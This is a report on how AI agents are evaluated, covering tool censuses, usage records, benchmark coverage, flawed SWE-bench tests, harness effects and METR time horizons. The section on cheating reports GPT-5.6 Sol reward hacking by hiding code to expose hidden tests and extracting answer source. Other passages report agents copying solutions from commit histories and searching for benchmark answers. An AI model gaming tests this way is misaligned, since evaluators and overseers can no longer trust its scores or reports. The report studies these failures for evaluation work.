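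A census of public servers also misses private ones. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that companies use their internal MCP servers more than public ones. The refund agent's order lookup would probably be internal, because no other shop needs it.

### Tools as an early warning

Despite these gaps, Stein argues that governments should monitor public tools, because new tools can appear there well before they reach most users. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did the same in August. The institute has already tried the method on payment tools in a project with the Bank of England.

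The proposal addresses a weakness of targeted testing, which depends on an up-to-date list of harmful uses. If hundreds of servers for moving cryptocurrency appear within a few months, evaluators have a reason to write tests for them before many people use them. The method is also easy to carry out because it needs no private data. But it can only show that a tool exists, and Stein recommends following it up with surveys, interviews and usage records.

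The public record of agent tools will also become less informative if present trends continue. A record of a browser tool shows very little about what agents do in the browser. Stein suggests instead tracking published "skills", which are written workflows that tell an agent how to combine its tools for a particular job. If agents start to write their own tools as needed, there may be no public record to monitor. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, although a developer still published those servers.

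*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, reported a larger count of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected in May 2026. Cohere searched seven directories, while Stein had excluded servers without stars, so the difference between their counts does not show a fourfold increase in three months.

Cohere found that only 2.6% of tools could perform a whole O\*NET task by themselves. Many of the rest do one part of a task, so an agent would have to combine several to finish the work. Tests of single tools are therefore a poor guide to whole jobs. Cohere found no tools for 419 of 923 occupations, though it could not see companies' internal servers and treats the 2.6% as a minimum. Like Stein's census, the study measures what developers have built, and Cohere states that it does not measure adoption.

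### What agents do through Anthropic's models

Usage records avoid some of these problems because each entry is something an agent tried to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude then classified each call based on its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far.

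Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. The rest were spread across areas such as customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, none of which exceeded a few per cent. Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having some human involvement. It classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

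The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. The figure could also be too low, since a customer may review the agent's work in software that Anthropic cannot see. Human involvement was lower on harder work, at 67% of calls for the most complex goals compared with 87% for the simplest.

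The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible call could be much higher. If tasks average 50 calls and none includes more than one irreversible call, 40% of tasks include one. With an average of five calls, the figure would be 4%. Anthropic cannot tell which is closer to the truth because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session.

Counting calls also overstates the share of long jobs. If a coding job took ten times as many calls as any other job, software could account for half of the calls but only one in eleven jobs. An evaluator therefore can't tell from this sample what share of deployed agents' jobs each kind of task makes up.

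Examining calls one at a time also misses harm that comes from a sequence. The refund agent leaked a customer's address by looking up an order and sending an email, both of which it does all day. The leak is visible only when those two calls are read together with the stranger's message. Anthropic's researchers had a related difficulty interpreting the calls that Claude rated riskiest. Some seemed to insert hidden code that steals passwords for other software, but many of these were probably security tests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades had gone through. To protect privacy, they also left out groups of similar calls that came from too few customers, so the rarest uses do not appear.

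Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, gives a fuller view because the company can follow a session from start to finish. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

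Anthropic notes that turn length rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and suggests that users were giving Claude more ambitious work as they came to trust it. The evidence for this explanation is at most suggestive, because the product and its users were changing at the same time, and a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

Records of how people supervise Claude Code show that new users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The agent's effective permissions thus widened without a new release from the developer. A test in which a person approves every action would represent a smaller share of sessions as users gain experience.

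All of this data comes from one company between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude Code's users are overwhelmingly programmers. The number of programmers may be growing faster than the number of other users. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

### Benchmarks mapped to occupations

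Benchmarks contain a lot of software work, as one would expect if software is half or more of what agents do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared safety benchmarks.) The paper included benchmarks in which a system acts repeatedly in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resemble real work.

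O\*NET arranges work as a tree, with 23 job families at the top, then occupations such as accountant, then tasks such as preparing journal entries. The team gave GPT-5 each benchmark task along with the tree and asked for every path that the task belonged to. A second tree covered general activities, such as getting information or coordinating with other people. Coverage is the share of a tree's paths that at least one benchmark task reaches:

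*c*(*E*, *T*) = |φ(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|

Here *E* is the set of benchmark tasks, φ(*E*) is the set of different paths they reach, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all paths in the tree *T*.

Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the tree of occupations and 85.4% of the tree of activities. The 56.5% seems to count only job families, since it equals 13 out of 23 and the individual benchmarks' scores are also multiples of 1/23. If so, ten job families had no benchmark tasks, and a family with one task counted as much as a family with a thousand. Coverage would almost certainly have been much lower if the team had required a task for every occupation.

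To save money, the team mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. This works well for finding which families a benchmark covers, but it affects the shares because large benchmarks don't contribute tasks in proportion to their size. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, has 16,833 tasks and contributed 300, about as many as benchmarks a fiftieth of its size. On a sample of 90 mappings, the human annotators' answers matched the model's about 90% of the time.

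Benchmark tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work as digital, but management had only 1.4% of the examples. Legal work was 70% digital and had 0.3% of the examples, and architecture and engineering was 71% digital and had 0.7%. The benchmarks also covered very little interaction with other people, which matters in most jobs.

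The 88% figure may be too high. A language model labelled each O\*NET task either digital or physical, with no other option even for a manager's difficult conversation with an employee. Current agents may be unable to take over much of the work it labelled digital. But even if the true figure were half as large, 1.4% of examples would be very few for a family that employs so many people and pays them so well.

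Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the pattern. Benchmark designers favour tasks they can state in a few lines and check automatically. A program can test a software fix in seconds, but nobody has a comparable test for a decision to reorganise a department.

### Employment or present use

Whether the benchmarks are skewed depends on what they should match. Stein sorted several records of AI use by occupation and compared them. Because of this sorting, the figures for tools differ slightly from those above. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' figure for employment.

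| Record | Unit | Share in computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public MCP servers | Downloads | 92% |
| Public MCP servers | Published tools | 66% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models | Tokens | 58% |
| Anthropic's API | Usage | 52% |
| Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity | Queries | 30% |
| US labour market | Jobs | 7.6% |

The OpenRouter and API figures include use that involves no agent, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, programming's share is at least four times as large in every record of use as it is in employment. Benchmarks that concentrate on programming look badly unrepresentative of the labour market but much closer to what agents do now. They may still contain too much programming to represent what Comet's users do, which includes booking flights and doing research.

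An evaluator who wants to know how often today's agents fail should weight results by present use, as in the formula for the overall failure rate. Employment or wages are better weights for estimating how much of the economy's work agents could do. The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of software tasks and 30% of everything else. A benchmark made up of 90% software tasks would give a failure rate of 7.5%. If software accounted for half of use, weighting by use would give 17.5%. Weighting by software's share of employment would give about 28%.

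Current use of agents is a flawed guide to what benchmarks should contain, because benchmarks partly determine that use. Developers train agents on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, such as programming, so agents get better at programming and programmers use them more. If managers rarely use agents, that could be because agents are bad at management, which could be partly because few benchmarks test it. Evaluators who matched benchmarks to current use would keep neglecting the areas where agents are about to spread. Employment data is a better guide to where agents might spread next, though it doesn't show which areas they will reach first. Expert judgements of feasibility may help predict that order. Cohere found that these judgements predicted which occupations had tools, while workers' own wishes about automation did not.

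Neither set of weights suits a safety evaluation well, because neither reflects how much harm a failure does. The online shop doesn't need either set and should weight its tests by its own records of refunds, exchanges and invoices.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is one of two benchmarks that try to cover a much wider range of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. OpenAI developed the tasks with professionals who had an average of 14 years of experience, and the tasks call for work such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, winning or drawing 47% of the comparisons, while GPT-5 did so in 38.8%, according to CoinGeek.

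Those comparisons used the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Wang and colleagues found that they covered 47.8% of the job families. No other benchmark covered more, and most of the benchmarks with thousands of tasks covered far less. But the public set averages only five tasks per occupation, and an agent that succeeded on all five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45% in that occupation, at 95% confidence. Succeeding on all 30 tasks per occupation in the full set would still only lower that limit to about 10%.

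The original GDPval results provide little evidence about agents because they concern a model's finished output. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models a command line and a web browser and runs them in a loop on the 220 public tasks. Graders choose the better of two models' results without knowing which model produced which, and these choices determine each model's rating, much as game results do in chess. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with a rating of 1890. The rating compares models with one another but doesn't measure how often their work would satisfy an employer, so it can't show whether the 47% has since become 60% or 90%.

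The Remote Labor Index measures acceptance by a client more directly. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. The index contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the projects were worth $144,000 in total and involved 358 freelancers. Scale AI says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

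When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed six of its 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores from July 2026 of 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With this many projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's score by almost five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the rise.

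Better models explain only part of that rise. The newer agents also ran in stronger scaffolds, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two, because its tokens cost more. Someone would have to run an older model in the new set-up to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

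In late 2025, the best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent did so on one in forty of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work across many fields. But GDPval consists largely of office documents, while many of the index's freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software for hours. Benchmarks presented as broad can evidently cover quite different mixes of work, and the index's mix resembles neither employment nor the present use of agents. Wang and colleagues put the index's coverage at 21.7%, but they had only nine of its projects, so the figure doesn't settle how broad it is.

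Human grading makes both benchmarks expensive to repeat, and automation has not solved this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched the human evaluators'. But it accepted far too many of the newer models' projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating that kind of software.

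Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores improve, but note that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an agent could do the whole job. A bookkeeper, for example, has to find out which invoices are missing and get them from the people who have them before filling in a spreadsheet.

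The benchmarks also grade only the finished file, although most of the MCP downloads in Stein's census were of tools that change something outside the agent. If an agent does harm with such tools while producing a good file, its score stays the same.

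## How far capability scores can be trusted

Most agent benchmarks are scored by software, so testers can run them on every new model without paying people to judge the work. But a result can reach a leaderboard before anyone has checked what the agent did. The score may therefore misstate how well the agent did on the benchmark's own tasks, whether or not those tasks resemble real work such as handling a shop's refunds and invoices.

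Capability scores can be too high or too low. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a model can score well without much general skill. Scores can be too low because, as Barnett and Thiergart observed, a failure may be caused by the test instead of the model. El Filali and Bedar (2026) list ambiguous instructions and broken harnesses as causes of such failures in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*.

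### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of coding agents. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report or request on GitHub that a project's developers later resolved. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and changes the code. The harness then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The changed code has to pass every test in both sets.

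Developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may depend on details that the report doesn't mention. One report is a request for a program that draws diagrams of code to read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If an agent solves the problem but gives its function another name, the test file fails to load and the harness records a failure. In another case, the developers fixed three bugs at once and tested for all three, but the benchmark's problem description covers only one. Agents often fixed that bug correctly but still failed the tests.

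OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found flaws in 82 problems (59.4%) that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The tests were too strict in 49 of these and checked for features the problem description didn't mention in 26. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

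The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 problems found to be flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to tell the best agents apart. The true share of flawed problems could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The audit was especially likely to miss tests that accept wrong fixes, because o3 would tend to pass those.

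Strict tests also reward a model for remembering the developers' fix. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project, Django, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Solving 31 problems adds 6.2 percentage points to a score, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. A rise of that size could easily come from memory alone, though this doesn't prove that it did.

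To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce some fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when GPT-5 gave it only the problem's identifier. Exposure to test material during training is called contamination.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers then examined each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about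 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro make scores too high. Their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. By either count, about a quarter of the tasks have other flaws, which should mostly make correct fixes fail. A model that passed everything else would score about 76%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed tasks that were supposedly unfair to them. They might have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it or looked it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects'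 commit histories.

OpenAI ran both audits, and it sells models that these benchmarks rank. It also chose the first set of problems by looking at where its own model failed. However, it published examples that anyone can compare with the public code, and in the second audit it had to admit that its advice had been poor. The gap between 200 and 249 suggests that the exact percentages are less certain than the existence of the problem.

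In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for building more reliable benchmarks. Its two main checks are that an agent can complete a task only if it has the skill being tested, and that the grader correctly identifies whether the agent completed the task. They found that τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. Similarly, a refund agent that refuses every request would pass a test that counts only wrongful payments. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

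A checklist can catch an agent that passes by doing nothing, and using one takes little effort. It would probably help less with the flaws in SWE-bench, because SWE-bench Verified was already an attempt to remove them. Before its release, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for overly specific tests and overly vague descriptions, but at least 82 flawed problems still got through. A strong model's repeated failures on the same problems exposed them. Designers therefore need to repeat the audit after good agents have attempted the tasks. AI reviewers make this cheaper, though the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in only 74% of the cases the AI review flagged.

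### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the median for people who completed the level. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same semi-private set of games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

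The harnesses differ in what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of cutting them off. Part of what ARC Prize calls a harness supplies the model's memory, so that part is scaffold in the sense used for the refund agent.

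| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

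The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. It is about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Even within the Standard harness, more reasoning didn't always help, as Astra scored twice as high with none as with a little.

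Two months earlier, two OpenAI employees had criticized the harness in the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They report that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. They argue that evaluators should use the settings that customers use in OpenAI's products.

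ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. Each side is right about a different use of the score. A shop that builds its refund agent with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the adapter result. To choose between OpenAI's model and another company's, the shop needs either Standard harness results or results for each model in a scaffold that suits that model.

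Comparisons can mislead when they mix scores from the two harnesses. TNW admits that it was among the outlets that set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. The improvement is large, but the headlines made it look larger. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives only the 99.9% figure and describes the benchmark as saturated.

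In "Holistic Agent Leaderboard" (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues describe a common harness for many benchmarks. It runs agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and removes common bugs that arise when each team writes its own test software. They used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run. They varied the scaffold as well as the model and reported costs alongside accuracy. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, which makes Astra's odd result at low effort less surprising.

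A shared harness deals well with bugs and unequal test conditions. METR (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of test software can be a modest source of error when the rest of the set-up stays similar. After moving from its own software to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both. The largest change was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 122 to 164 minutes on the time-horizon measure explained below. All five results stayed within the old margins of error.

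But a score from a shared harness doesn't show how a model would do in a better scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in a shared harness, which underestimated what the model could achieve by 37 points. Trying several scaffolds, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard did, helps if one of them suits the model. ARC Prize now publishes both of its results with clear labels, which is probably the best a leaderboard can do.

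Reporting costs addresses a narrower concern, that a high score may simply reflect a larger budget. Astra's better result cost less, so a larger budget cannot explain it. Cost figures also allow a comparison with people. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A buyer needs both the score and the cost, but the cost does not reveal a faulty grader or a memory setting that holds a model back.

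### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 2024 protocol added up success rates at seven task lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's current measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that task takes a person two hours, the model's horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes it in ten minutes.

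METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. The agent then attempts each task about six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

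*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

The fitting process picks the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives

*t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, at which the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. For a buyer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five, the relevant figure is therefore 70 minutes, and even that applies only to tasks like METR's.

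Such a flat curve makes the 50% point hard to locate. If the slope stayed the same and Opus 4.6 were predicted to complete 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would rise from 12 hours to about 24. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more, so ten percentage points on those tasks amounts to about three tasks. METR's 95% interval for the model's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

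The human completion times for long tasks are also unreliable. METR timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. METR (2026) calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Several of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed, because noisy data tends to exaggerate extremes. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

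Several reasonable choices in the analysis also shift the result. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks, so removing them lowered the horizon even though the altered results were strictly better. METR also found that an error in its fitting method had made the curves too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

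None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a horizon of 50 or 100 hours would be an extrapolation from shorter work. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite, a warning it added on 8 May 2026 with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October, the page showed no update after 8 May, so METR's public record has no dependable horizon for the strongest models released since.

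One remedy is to add tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It changed another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These changes narrowed the uncertainty: the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But four months later, METR again warned about the suite's ceiling.

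New tasks also change what the horizon measures. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6, though neither model had changed. The best horizon's doubling time, measured from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and evaluators who update a benchmark need to do at least that much, or they will mistake a change in the tasks for progress.

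Keeping tasks private helps prevent the kind of memorisation that OpenAI found with SWE-bench. Most of METR's tasks are private, and most models get similar results with or without the public ones. Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, 40% lower than on the full suite, almost entirely because of four public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of task. If so, the gap shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's result. Even a high score on private tasks doesn't guarantee that a skill generalises, since developers may train on tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones, as Kapoor and colleagues note.

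The horizon applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. In an earlier note, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR's tasks are also well specified, like GDPval's. Its human testers are closer to new hires than to people who know a project well, so a 12-hour horizon represents less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

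### When an agent cheats

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more reward hacking from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

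METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs give horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how the cheating is counted. Counting it as success is the hardest choice to defend if the horizon is meant to reflect software skill, because an agent that steals an answer hasn't shown that it could work it out. Counting it as failure can underestimate that skill, because Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The interval of 13 to 11,400 hours is so wide that the central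 estimate of 71 hours is almost meaningless.

The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is the most cautious of the three, but it is too high if METR's reviewers missed any cheating, because missed cheating still counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It considers the suite unreliable beyond 16 hours because there are too few long tasks, so the other two figures, which are far higher, would be doubtful even if Sol had never cheated.

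The usual remedy is to read the agents' trajectories. METR searches its trajectories with language models and keywords, and staff also look through them by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. A full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves could in theory finish in about a day. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also uses a language model to help people inspect its trajectories. This revealed behavior that an accuracy score alone would have hidden. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

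The record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no single review is sure to find everything important in it. They recommend publishing the records so that others can check them. But published records would reveal a good deal about tasks that evaluators want to keep private. Evaluators could release the records when they retire a task, though by then the score may already have influenced a decision.

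Reviewing runs for cheating also doesn't settle how to score the runs where it is found. METR's reviewers found enough cheating to know that the horizon was unreliable, but they still had three defensible ways to treat those runs. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again, which replaces the disputed result with an ordinary success or failure. In January, METR removed or corrected some tasks that were easy to cheat on, but by June Sol was cheating on the revised suite. A more capable agent can find loopholes that the task's author and earlier agents missed, so this work has to continue with each new model.

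Clearer instructions might also reduce the cheating. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often an agent cheats. If so, the shop can't assume its refund agent will rarely cheat just because tests with different instructions found a low rate of cheating, especially if the shop rewards the agent for closing requests but doesn't say how it should close them.

METR's own test had failed, but it still had to say whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it would not make it possible to fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

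## How consistently agents succeed

Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents with the same average score, each handling 90% of requests correctly, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The first agent fails on every warranty dispute, a tenth of all requests, and succeeds on everything else. The second has a one in ten chance of failing on any request. The shop can use the first agent safely by sending warranty disputes to an employee, but it can't separate out the second agent's failures this way because any request might go wrong.

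### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds dependable. But if a task takes 100 steps, the steps are independent and any error ruins the result, the agent completes the task with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

This assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − *r*). Repairing half of the errors raises success on the whole task to about 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 90%. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes several ways to catch or repair errors. For example, a separate checker can examine an action before the scaffold carries it out, or the agent can review a failed attempt and try again. However, repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong, and some errors can't be undone,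 such as when the refund agent sends money to the wrong person and can't call it back.

Errors are not independent either, since an agent that misreads an order number will probably make several mistakes as a result. When errors cluster like this, more runs have none, so 37% may be too low even for an agent that never corrects its mistakes.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 also differ from what you would get by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. If each hour of human work carried the same risk of failure, a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's figure is about 70 minutes. The model does worse on short tasks, and better on very long ones, than it would if the risk were constant, presumably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Multiplying step success rates gives a useful warning, but evaluators still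 have to run whole tasks, several times each.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of the same task. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an evaluator runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

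pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

and the evaluator averages them over all tasks. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The second formula is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. For example, if 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 210 ways to pick four runs and 70 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%. Raising the 80% success rate to the fourth power would give 41%, a method that overestimates pass^4 on average.

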